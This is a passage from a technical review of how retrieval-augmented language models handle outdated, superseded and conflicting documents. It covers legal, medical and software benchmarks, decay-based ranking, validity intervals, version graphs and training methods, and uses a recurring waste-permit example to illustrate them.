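Ahmed and colleagues describe earlier experiments on conflicts between a model's memory and its documents. These experiments swapped names in a passage, supplied coherent evidence for a false answer, or used real documents that contradicted the model. They showed that a document can override a correct memory. Many of them used documents that had never been correct, so they did not test information that had become outdated. *HoH* (2025), which tested RAG with outdated passages, found that retrieving only outdated information did more harm than retrieving nothing relevant.

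The documents can also contradict each other, regardless of what the model remembers. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) sorts the results of a search into five categories and defines a good answer for each.

| Relation between the sources | What the answer should do |
|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | Combine the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
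| Outdated information | Prefer the newest, perhaps mentioning older figures |
| Misinformation | Ignore the inaccurate source |

Annotators applied these categories to 458 questions with real search results. They found 62 conflicts caused by outdated information and only five caused by misinformation. One question was how many people have visited the International Space Station. The sources give 258 as of May 2022 and 279 as of March 2024. A good answer gives 279 and explains that 258 is an older count, rather than presenting the two figures as a disagreement.

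Models often can't tell the categories apart. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the right one 65% of the time. Telling a model the correct category helped a lot with conflicting opinions, where suitable answers from the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 36% to 88%. For outdated information and misinformation together, suitable answers rose only from 74% to 80%, or about four more questions. This gain is much smaller than the one from stating an end date in the two-date experiment, perhaps because a model that knows something is outdated still has to work out which source it is.

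A model that prefers the newest source would also give the wrong limit to the inspector who asks about 2025. A pair of documents can belong to two categories at once. For example, the Harrow Lane permit is outdated on tonnage but complements the amendment on everything else.

### Overruled precedents

A legal text can lose its force while its wording stays the same. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), which examines the limits of RAG in law, the formal foundations for representing enactment, amendment and repeal are fairly well understood. Representing court decisions that change the effect of an older text remains an open problem, partly because a decision can bind some courts and not others.

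Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested the most clear-cut form of this problem, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. In the first task, models received the full later opinion, typically about 17,600 words long, and had to name every case it overruled. In the second, they had to confirm the overruling by answering "true", "false" or "unknown". The third task asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

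| Model | Named the overruled cases | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

Zhang and colleagues infer that the models rely on simple logic about dates and don't understand the legal reasoning. The last column isn't strong evidence even of simple logic. The right answer was always "true" in the second task and always "false" in the third, so a program that always output "false" would score 0% on the second and 100% on the third, close to Qwen3's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right cases for 173 opinions but confirmed the overruling for only 100, answering "unknown" 131 times. A model that can name the overruled case has probably found the passage, so many of the "unknown"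 answers may be due to excessive caution.

The errors in the first task are easier to interpret. One model's answer included only one of the two earlier cases that *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's output listed a 1914 decision as overruling a case from 1925. GPT-5's accuracy was 82% for decisions since 1954 but 35% for those from 1810 to 1881, although the older group has 17 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, from 75% to 65%.

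A practising lawyer usually has the older case and needs to know whether any later one overruled it, but this test gives the model the later opinion. The test also excludes cases that courts have limited or discredited without overruling them. The models tested date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

### Changed medical guidance

Many changes in medical advice are documented, and several tests measure whether models recall the latest version. Ahmed and colleagues found that all 12 models they tested were less accurate on recent medical reversals than on long-settled ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% on the settled reversals and 87% on the recent ones, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 97% and 61%, though the two sets contain different questions.

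Systematic reviews pool the research on one medical question. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found 512 questions on which an updated review had changed the verdict to "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". One is whether probiotics protect very premature babies from a dangerous bowel disease. A 2014 review strongly supported probiotics, while a 2023 review called for more trials. Mistral 24B answered that probiotics work and cited the 2014 review.

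Across eight models from 2023 to early 2025, between 32% and 41% of answers matched the outdated verdict. Random guessing among the three verdicts would match it 33% of the time. The models also scored poorly against the latest verdicts, so the test shows that they didn't know the answers well, but it is only weak evidence that they preferred old ones. Such a preference could plausibly come from training data, since the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of newer ones in the public training data of one of the models, OLMo 2. Adding the top result from a search of medical papers raised the scores of five models by 3 to 16 points out of 100.

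Remembering which advice applied in an earlier year is harder. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between versions of a guideline. GPT-5 chose the up-to-date answer 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. On questions about the older guideline, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current one. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on the older guidelines from 38% to 52%. Another raised it to 44% but slightly lowered its accuracy on current guidelines.

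Guan and colleagues also asked models whether the old and new statements were correct in each year from 2000 to 2026. If a model has learned when the guideline changed, its answers should switch in that year. GPT-5's answers did so in about 4% of cases, and 78% of its answer patterns were inconsistent. The test is demanding because each pattern consists of 54 answers. A model that got each answer right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would produce only 19% of its patterns without errors.

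A model given both versions doesn't have to rely on memory. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested this on 1,709 guideline changes. Each model received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then wrote an updated recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 14 models, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers, and 91.6% were clinically correct, but only 77.9% included the whole change. For the small Qwen3 4B, the figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%.

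Outdated content explains only a small part of this shortfall. Qwen3 4B kept it in 5.9% of its answers. Other common mistakes were leaving out a condition and giving the wrong strength or patient group for a recommendation. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3%, but raised the share of complete answers only from 58.5% to 59.3%. Outdated content was most common when the new guideline changed the strength of a recommendation or the patients it covered, and least common when the guideline added something new.

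GPT-5 extracted the changes, verified them and graded the answers, so its misreadings could affect the results. Two clinicians checked 300 answers and found a similar pattern. Of these, 277 recognised the change and 156 included all of it. The clinicians judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically wrong. Similarly, if a report on Harrow Lane gave the new limit of 7,000 tonnes without its start date, somebody checking the plant's output for June 2026 would apply the wrong limit.

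## Ranking and storing documents by time

Models are far better at judging whether a rule still applies when their input gives the rule's end date or includes the document that replaced it. Ordinary search doesn't ensure that the input contains either. In *HoH*'s tests, search components that usually found the current passage also returned an outdated one for more than half of the questions.

A system builder can account for time before the model reads any documents. The easiest options are to lower the scores of old documents or to give a reranker the date of each document, since both need only those dates. Recording when each statement applies, or which version replaced which, takes more work because a person or program has to extract that information from the documents.

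### Scores that fall with age

A common method halves a document's score every time a fixed period, called the half-life, passes:

*score = relevance × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life).*

Suppose the buyer's lawyers ask which waste rules the Harrow Lane plant must follow, and the half-life is two years. The search finds an 11-year-old binding regulation that is still in force, with a relevance of 0.9. It also finds a consultant's blog post from six months ago, with a relevance of 0.5.

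- Regulation: 0.9 × 0.5^5.5 = 0.02
- Blog post: 0.5 × 0.5^0.25 = 0.42

The blog post scores about 21 times as high as the regulation it comments on. If the search finds five such posts and the system passes on only five passages, the model doesn't receive the regulation.

A half-life of more than 12.4 years would rank the regulation first. But at that rate, the 2022 permit would keep 77% of its score and the amendment 96%, so the decay would hardly separate Harrow Lane's two tonnage limits. Another option is to set a floor on the decay factor. The personal memory system in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) combines a 30-day half-life with a recency floor of 0.15. With the same floor, the regulation in the example would score 0.135, still well below the blog post.

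Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, adds the two components instead of multiplying them:

*score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life).*

With α at 0.7 and the same two-year half-life, the regulation ranks above the blog post, 0.64 to 0.60. With α at 0.3, the blog post ranks higher, 0.74 to 0.29. The order changes at an α of about 0.67, and the builder cannot tell from the documents whether to set α above or below that value.

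Grofsky tested the formula on 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities, using five queries such as "latest SQL injection vulnerabilities" and a half-life of 14 days.

| Ranking method | Queries with the newest relevant item in the top ten | Share of the top ten on topic |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0 of 5 | 84% |
| Top 50 by similarity, then newest first | 1 of 5 | 80% |
| Formula with α = 0.7 | 2 of 5 | 76% |
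| Formula with α = 0.3 | 3 of 5 | 68% |

Five queries are too few to measure the gain precisely, and an α of 0.3 was the best setting Grofsky tried. The newest item about privilege escalation ranked 2,173rd by similarity, and the formula raised it only to 104th. Only one of the five newest items was among the 50 most similar, so a reranker that receives only those 50 can't return the other four. The system therefore has to use dates to select candidates as well as to order them.

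The right settings also vary between collections. On a set of about 850,000 login records, both test queries failed with α = 0.7 and a 14-day half-life but succeeded with α = 0.3 and a three-day half-life. *Chronofy* (2026) reports that the best decay rate ranged from 0 for stable medical diagnoses to 10 for political events, and that finding it requires expertise or labelled examples.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives each kind of fact its own shelf life. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's current status, and the patient's old and new cancer treatments match the question equally well. The new treatment is ten days old and has a shelf life of 98 days, so it keeps 90% of its score. The score of a genetic test result in the same record should fall much more slowly.

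Separate decay rates work for facts that gradually become less reliable, such as a blood pressure reading, but not for facts that expire on a fixed day, such as a permit limit.

### Rerankers that see dates

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models reranking dated search results weigh the dates sensibly or simply favour whatever looks new. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, they added false dates to passages and left the rest of the text unchanged.

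Seven models each ranked 100 passages for every query in two TREC collections. The researchers then put a publication date in front of each passage, from 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the bottom-ranked one, and had each model rank them again. The instructions were to rank by relevance only. These are the results for the 2022 collection.

| Model | Average change in rank | Top ten newer by |
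|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0 places | 1.40 years |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.3 places | 1.46 years |
| GPT-4 | 2.3 places | 1.86 years |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4 places | 2.18 years |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.7 places | 2.79 years |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 places | 2.97 years |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.3 places | 4.78 years |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B did best on both collections, though both were still affected. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the largest single change, moving one passage 95 places. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures may not apply to current rerankers.

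The experiment probably also overstates the bias. The top passages received the oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer, even if the model ignored the dates. The design as described has no second ranking with neutral or reversed dates to measure how much reshuffling happens anyway. The shifts are also small compared with the maximum of 90 years, which sorting purely by date would have produced.

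In a second test, four of the models chose between two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. The researchers dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, then asked the models to choose again. Llama 3 8B changed its choice for 25% of pairs on average and Qwen2.5 72B for 9%. This test also had no control for changes that any added text might cause.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) provides better-controlled evidence by comparing models' choices between two answers before and after swapping which one is labelled as recent. Most of the six models favoured answers labelled as recent, and their written reasons hardly ever mentioned the date. A builder therefore can't detect this bias by asking the reranker to explain its ranking.

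Telling a reranker to prefer recent text doesn't necessarily help either. *When Old Facts Return* describes a test with 130 facts about software, each of which had changed once. With plain RAG, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B answered 62% of the questions correctly, and 36% of its answers gave the old value. With a reranker told to favour recent relevant statements, accuracy was 59% and outdated answers rose to 42%. Sorting everything by time of arrival reduced outdated answers to 1%, but the model then attempted only 72 of the 130 questions, probably because recent statements about other facts had crowded out the relevant one.

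Ahmed and colleagues, whose experiments showed how often outdated documents overturn correct answers, also tested a fixed rule that combines similarity with dates:

*score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text has explicit wording about replacement.*

Recency is the document's year, scaled from 0 (the oldest year in the index) to 1 (the newest). Each question had one up-to-date and two outdated documents. The table shows the poisoning rate with similarity alone, then with the hybrid reranker.

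| Field and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

With correct dates, the reranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, although the smallest reduction could be due to chance. Poisoning still exceeded 50% in all four cases. Without dates, the reranker made little difference, and with wrong dates, it never selected the up-to-date document.

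One weakness of the rule is that a document's recency depends on what else is in the index. If Harrow Lane's index runs from 2022 to 2026, the amendment has an advantage of 0.5 over the permit. Adding a statute from 1267 raises the permit's recency from 0 to 0.995 and shrinks the amendment's advantage to 0.003.

### Storing when each statement applies

A validity interval lets the system filter statements by time instead of scoring them by it. The system works out which date the question concerns, removes every statement whose interval excludes that date, and ranks the rest by relevance. The 11-year-old regulation has a start date and no end date, so it ranks first with a relevance score of 0.9, ahead of the blog post, which keeps its 0.5. Harrow Lane's old tonnage limit is removed, however closely it matches the question.

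The records for the permit might look like this:

| Statement | Applies from | Applies until | Date of source | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 12,000 tonnes | 14 March 2022 | 30 June 2026 | 14 March 2022 | Limit of 7,000 tonnes |
| Limit of 7,000 tonnes | 1 July 2026 | March 2032 | 9 February 2026 | – |
| Rules on noise, waste and inspections | 14 March 2022 | March 2032 | 14 March 2022 | – |

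Someone asking what the company could have known in January 2026 can use the source's date to exclude the amendment, which the regulator had not yet issued. Another field should record the type of source, so that the system can treat a regulation as binding and a blog post as commentary.

The record must also distinguish a rule with no end date from one whose end date nobody has checked. Models tend to trust a record that wrongly lists a replaced document as in force. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 caught most of these errors again when the prompt presented the same entry as an unverified note from an automated tagger. The system should therefore store where each entry came from and tell the model.

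*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests date filtering on 312 questions about German statutes. The system extracts the date of the events from the question and searches only the versions of the statutes in force on that date. In one question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. This was unlawful at the time but would have been lawful under a rule that took effect on 24 August 2017.

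Filtering substantially improved the answers to every type of question. The models tested on questions about older law included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Web search improved answers inconsistently and favoured recent law even when the events were in the past. Prior and colleagues conclude that systems should treat validity as a hard constraint.

However, the filter depends on good data. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes, so the researchers used a private website. A wrong end date does more damage in a filter than in a decay formula, because the filter removes the rule completely. Every question in the test depends on a change in the law, so the results don't show how much filtering would help with a lawyer's ordinary questions.

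Combining a validity interval with decay can still penalize a statement for its age while it is in force. The time component of the score in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* is 0.05 outside a statement's validity interval and 0.5^(age ÷ 30 days) inside it, so a statement still in force gets less than 0.05 once it is about 130 days old. On 1 December, the 7,000-tonne limit has applied for 153 days and would get 0.03, less than the expired limit it replaced. This flaw would matter for long-lived rules, but the full method still beat plain similarity on 138 synthetic questions, putting the right passage first 62% of the time instead of 31% on the held-out portion.

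### Linking versions of a document

For records like these, the system must take into account that the amendment changes the permit. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) stores such relationships in a graph. Each document links to its versions in order, and each version links to its own passages. A model identifies which document and version a question concerns, and the system searches only that version's passages.

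The graph also stores the changes between versions. If someone asks when a program gained a feature, searching the manuals can't produce the answer, because every later manual describes the feature but none records when it was added. VersionRAG compares neighbouring versions in advance, and a model writes descriptions of the differences that the system can look up later.

The tests used 869 questions about software documentation and 547 about five amended UK acts. These are the results with GPT-5.4 mini:

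| System | Software | UK acts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 40.5% | 24.5% |
| Version graph without stored changes | 87.4% | 70.4% |
| Full VersionRAG | 94.4% | 74.8% |

A system can get most of the gain without a graph. A simpler system that labels every passage with its document and version, then filters on those labels, scored 85.5% on the software questions, compared with 86.1% for the graph without stored changes on the same index. Storing changes helps mainly with differences that no document states, where it raised accuracy from 59% to 86%. About a third of the software questions were about changes, so a system that gets fewer such questions would gain less from storing changes.

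Missing versions make the answers less precise, but not many more of them are wrong. When Stuhlmann and colleagues kept only 26% of the versions, the system identified the exact version that introduced a change 20% of the time, compared with 82% with all versions. But 85% of the time it still identified the right pair of remaining versions, one before and one after the change. So if a seller's file has gaps, the system can at least report that a limit changed between two known dates.

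Version order doesn't always match date order. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, because developers maintain several lines of a program at once. VersionRAG assumes a single line of versions and can't answer questions about what changed in a given quarter. The buyer's lawyers ask about a date, so they would need validity intervals as well as version links.

The UK acts are also easier to work with than Harrow Lane's permit, because each version is a complete text with the amendments already included. The Harrow Lane amendment is a separate notice that someone has to apply to the permit. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models updated statutes from amendment instructions. The updated text exactly matched the official version in 50% of cases for single amendments and 21% for chains of amendments.

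### Letting new facts retire old ones

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, a program that creates supersession records automatically. It breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Harrow Lane plant", "annual limit" and "12,000 tonnes". When a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the program gives the old record an end date and a link to its replacement. Later searches for the current limit skip the closed record.

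The program doesn't rely on similarity to detect replacements because similarity barely distinguishes contradictions from restatements. In a sample of labelled pairs, contradictory statements had an average similarity of 0.81 and restatements of the same fact 0.80, because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

Yadav's company develops MemStrata. The tests used a 7B model and four sets of 20 to 30 changed facts. When the model had to answer, plain RAG gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time and MemStrata 0% to 3%. The paper's headline accuracy comparison, 95% to 100% for MemStrata and 20% to 47% for plain RAG, is less fair because plain RAG could decline to answer and often did. When both had to answer, MemStrata scored 93% to 100% and plain RAG 63% to 85%.

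The test statements were simple templates in which only one value changed. On messier text, the program's success rate at extracting the facts fell from about 97% to 44%. A regulator's legal prose may be closer to the messier text.

MemStrata also treats the last statement to arrive as the newest. If somebody loads the seller's folders in the wrong order, the 2022 permit could arrive after the amendment and restore the 12,000-tonne limit. A variant in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* avoids this by keeping the value with the latest stated time. For the permit, that time has to be the effective date, not the date of the notice.

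### When an old value returns

Reading an old statement again can undo a correct replacement. In a later paper, *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav gave the program the old and new versions of the 130 software facts, and the model answered 98.5% of the questions correctly. Yadav then added every old statement again, as if somebody had reopened an old file. Accuracy fell to 10.8%, below the 53.1% of plain RAG, because the program treated each repeated statement as a new change.

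A guard that blocks the reactivation of retired values restored accuracy to 97.7%. Yadav added the guard after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases, so the figure may be too high. The guard also gives the wrong answer when a value really changes back.

Suppose the Harrow Lane system records limits of 12,000, then 7,000, then 12,000 tonnes. The last entry could come from a sales manager's letter in November that repeats the old figure, in which case the limit is still 7,000. Or the regulator could have restored the old limit after a successful appeal. A program given only the values and their order must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A more capable model would have the same problem, because its input would also be identical in both cases.

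The system also needs a record of who made the change and with what authority. For the tonnage limit, it could accept changes only from documents issued by the regulator and flag any other conflicting figure for a lawyer. It would have to verify where each document came from, since an old or forged one can also appear to restore a limit.

Even with correct records, the system has to decide how much history to show the model. The 7B model answered 95.4% of questions about the current value correctly when the input contained only that value, but accuracy fell to 84.6% when the input also included the old value, as "was A; is now B". Larger models may lose less accuracy, but a cautious system would show only current values by default and retrieve the history when a question requires it, such as when the buyer asks which limit applied while Harrow Lane earned its 2025 profits.

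## Training models to use dates

Stating a document's end date can make training unnecessary. The large models that Ahmed and colleagues tested applied an explicit end date almost perfectly with no special training. Training could still help where better metadata can't:

- Nobody has recorded an end date, so the model has to work it out from the text.
- The record is wrong, and the model has to notice.
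- The model is small and often fails even with the end date in front of it.
- The model answers from memory, which has no metadata.

Much of the research on training models to use dates is about memory, so only some of it helps a model reading a buyer's file.

### Dates in the training text

Training text usually comes without dates, so a model may learn the names of three chief executives of a company without learning which came last. A simple remedy is to train a separate model for each period, but *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) points out that somebody then has to reconcile the models.

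In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained a single model with the date written in front of each training text. They used T5, an early Google model, and tested it on nine kinds of facts, with a separate query for every year in which a fact held. T5 did poorly at first, improved after training on news, and improved further when the dates were added. The dated model's predictions about future changes were also more realistic, and it was easier to update with new text.

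*TiMoE* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which a model is made up of several parts, called experts, that cover different periods. The system switches off every expert whose period is after the question's date. It was about 3% more accurate than ordinary models of similar size that received the date in the prompt.

A text's date shows when it was written, not when its contents stopped applying. A trade magazine article dated 2022 would correctly teach the model that Harrow Lane's limit was 12,000 tonnes in 2022, but the model would need another text to learn that the limit fell in July 2026.

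### Moving a model to a chosen year

A developer can also adjust a model that has finished its main training. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia tables to produce 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 70B's training data runs to September 2022, but its answers matched the facts as of 2019 best.

To move the model to 2022, they fine-tuned it on 5,000 questions with that year's answers and no date in the prompt. They chose questions the model could already answer at least some of the time, because training on unfamiliar facts may teach a model to make things up. The table shows how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

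| Llama 2 70B | Answers for 2022 | Answers for 2021 | Best match in any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Prompt gives 2022 and five examples | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned to 2021 | 20.8 | 29.2 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned adaptively | 25.7 | 23.5 | 57.9 |

The unchanged model scored far higher when an answer from any year counted, which suggests that it often gave an answer that was correct for a different year. However, the scores in the last column are also higher because they use the best match among many possible answers.

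Fine-tuning a model to 2022 improved its score for that year by 10.7 points, only slightly more than the 10.2 points gained with a good prompt. The main advantage of fine-tuning is that users don't have to supply the year and the examples. Fine-tuning on answers from random years didn't make the model more up to date, so the gain doesn't come just from learning the answer format.

This method gives the model the same year for every question, which wouldn't suit the inspector who asks about Harrow Lane's output in 2025. That year may also be inconsistent, since shifting the years in the Stanford study's fine-tuning examples rarely moved the tense-based year to its target.

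For the adaptive version, Zhao and colleagues found the latest year for which the model seemed to know the answer to each training question, then trained it to state that year before answering. This lowered the score on the 2022 answers by about two points but gave the best score across all years. The stated year also helps the reader. If a model answers "12,000 tonnes" and adds that its knowledge dates from 2022, a lawyer knows to look for an amendment.

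### Training models to follow documents

In *KnowPO*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used preference training to teach models when to follow a document and when to rely on memory. Each prompt contains four passages. In some prompts, one passage answers the question but contradicts the model's memory, and the preferred answer follows the passage. In the others, no passage answers the question, and the preferred answer comes from memory. The rejected answers ignore a useful passage or pick a wrong name from the text.

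After training, Baichuan2 7B followed the contradicting passage 81% of the time, up from 44%. When the passages were irrelevant, it kept to its own answer 39% of the time, up from 10%. It also improved on medical questions, although the passages there were easier.

The training rewards a model for following whatever passage answers the question, whether or not the answer is current or true, and some of the passages contain invented answers. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who the Democratic candidate is in the 2024 US presidential election. If a passage reports that Kamala Harris has replaced Joe Biden, the preferred answer is Harris. If the passages are irrelevant, the preferred answer is Biden, which was already out of date. This training would probably make a model more likely to answer 12,000 tonnes when given only Harrow Lane's 2022 permit.

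Reinforcement learning can have the same limitation. In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions where documents contradict each other and questions where documents contradict the model's memory. When one kind produced a weaker training signal, the program gave the model extra attempts at questions of that kind. On ConflictBank, a test of conflicting evidence, Qwen2.5 7B scored 82.8 with this method, compared with 76.6 after standard reinforcement learning.

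The reward in *ReCon* is 1 if the answer matches the expected one and 0 otherwise, with no separate credit for judging dates. ConflictBank includes temporal discrepancies, according to *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026), but the main results don't show how well the models handled them. Such a reward could still teach a model to use dates if the expected answer changed with the date of the question, which depends more on the training data than on the reward.

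A developer could also label each training document as in force, replaced, partly amended or unchecked, and reward answers that use the label. The model might then learn to follow labels without checking them against the text, because if 99% of the labels are right, it loses at most 1% of its reward by doing so. Untrained models already rely too readily on a false "in force" entry, so the training data should include wrong labels that another document in the file contradicts. Too many wrong labels would teach the model to ignore good records. Each label should therefore name its source, so that the model can learn to rely on a regulator's register more than a seller's index.

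### Learning to ignore later knowledge

Some questions require a model to ignore what happened later. Somebody testing an investment strategy on data from 2019, for example, needs predictions that don't draw on the model's memory of 2020. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, call the use of such knowledge leakage. They argue that training on good answers isn't enough, because the same answer can be acceptable for one cutoff date and wrong for another. Their method trains the model to criticise answers instead:

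1. Each example starts with a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer.
2. GPT-5.4 writes a short critique that explains whether the answer uses information from after the cutoff. It ends with a verdict of right or wrong. For questions about a single event, GPT-5.4 also sees the event's true date.
3. Qwen2.5 7B or 14B trains to produce the critique and verdict when given the question, cutoff and answer.
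4. In the test, the trained model answers new questions directly, without writing a critique.

For one question, a model must use only information available by 10 June 2018 to say when rescuers freed twelve boys and their football coach from a flooded cave in Thailand. The candidate answer is 10 July 2018. GPT-5.4 marked it wrong because the rescue hadn't happened by the cutoff, so the model should have answered that it didn't know.

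Another example is a request for facts about the 2020 Olympics as of 1 January 2020. GPT-5.4 accepted the claim that the opening ceremony was planned for July. It rejected the claim that the torch relay "began" in March, because the relay was only scheduled at that point. Similarly, a report on Harrow Lane written in April 2026 should say that the tonnage limit will fall in July, not that it has fallen.

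For single events, the researchers set the cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before the event. They also varied the wording of the restriction and placed it before or after the question, which produced 12 versions of each question. The results below are percentages. The last two columns come from a task in which models wrote encyclopedia-style facts about a topic.

| Model and method | Event dates leaked | Claims leaked | Claims supported before the cutoff |
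|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 76.8 | 21.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, examples in the prompt | 21.8 | 26.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on good answers | 35.5 | 20.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on critiques | 0.8 | 14.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, prompt only | 69.8 | 23.3 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained on critiques | 5.8 | 11.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.4, prompt only | 22.3 | 13.3 | 81.4 |

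The drop from 76.8% to 0.8% does not show that the model learned to compare dates, because every cutoff in that test falls before the event. "I don't know" is therefore always the right answer, and a model that refused every such question would score a perfect 0%. The test would need some cutoffs after the event to rule this out. The paper's headline figure for the 7B model, a reduction of 41.89 percentage points, is the average of this 76-point drop and a 7.8-point drop on the encyclopedia task.

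The encyclopedia task is better evidence because the model can give the requested facts without leaking. Leakage fell for both trained models, and the share of claims with support from before the cutoff rose. But the remaining share, claims with no support from either period, also rose, from 16.5% to 19.7% for the 7B model and from 7.2% to 14.4% for the 14B model. The training seems to have replaced some later facts with false or unsupported claims.

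The part of the critiques about time matters. When the critiques covered only factual accuracy, the 7B model leaked 22.0% of its claims, about the same as with no training. The model also didn't just memorise one wording. When the researchers trained it on one phrasing or position of the cutoff and tested it on another, it leaked at most 4.5% of event dates and 19% of claims.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, used reinforcement learning to teach the same skill. The model lists dated pieces of evidence before it makes a prediction, and a checker counts those from after the cutoff. The model answers each question several times. If any of these answers contains later evidence, every answer in the group gets the reward

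*reward = e^(−0.5 × number of later claims).*

An answer scores 1 if it contains no later claims, 0.61 if it contains one, and 0.37 if it contains two. Prediction quality counts only when no answer in the group leaks, so the model can't make up for a leak with a better prediction. If each answer has a 10% chance of leaking, a group of eight is leak-free 43% of the time, and this share rises as the model learns to leak less. The reward for leak-free groups also depends on how well the model uses evidence, which discourages it from avoiding leaks by listing almost nothing.

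The tests covered ranking shares, predicting athletes' pay and predicting court decisions. Leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Predictions improved by 6–13% where the earlier evidence was informative and otherwise stayed about the same.

Excluding sources that did not yet exist on the date of the question is a different skill from discarding outdated evidence, which requires checking that this date falls within a statement's validity interval. The training in these two papers could help a model leave the amendment out of an answer about what Harrow Lane's managers knew in January 2026. But on 1 December both documents are available, and a model that had learned only to exclude later sources would accept both limits.

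Neither *ReCon* nor *TEMPO* gives a reward specifically for rejecting a superseded document, and it's unclear whether anyone has trained a model with such a reward. Critiques would be fairly easy to adapt. The teacher model could receive each statement's end date and explain why "12,000 tonnes" is right on 30 June 2026 and wrong a day later.

### Changing the choice of words without training

Developers can also change how a model chooses each word without changing its weights. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring two kinds of confidence for each document. Before answering, the model reads each document separately and estimates the probability that the document contains enough information to answer the question. At every word of the answer, the system also measures the model's confidence in the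 next word when it reads only that document. The document's confidence score is the sum of the two.

The model normally gives every possible next word a score based on all the documents. The new method adjusts it:

*new score = score with all documents + ε × (score with the most confident document − score with the least confident document).*

The weight ε is the gap between the two documents' confidence scores, up to a maximum of 1.

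To test this, the researchers built DRQA, which has 568 questions about invented company facts. In the smaller version, each question comes with one correct document, one with a false answer, one with an outdated answer and two that are irrelevant. The outdated documents are between six months and three years old. A model wrote them in the present tense, as if current, and the researchers excluded labels such as "archived". The date is therefore the only sign that a document is outdated, unless the outdated answer itself mentions an earlier period.

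| Model | Five documents, normal | Five documents, new method | Ten documents, normal | Ten documents, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 11.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 17.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3 medium (14B) | 15.0% | 20.3% | 10.9% | 12.3% |

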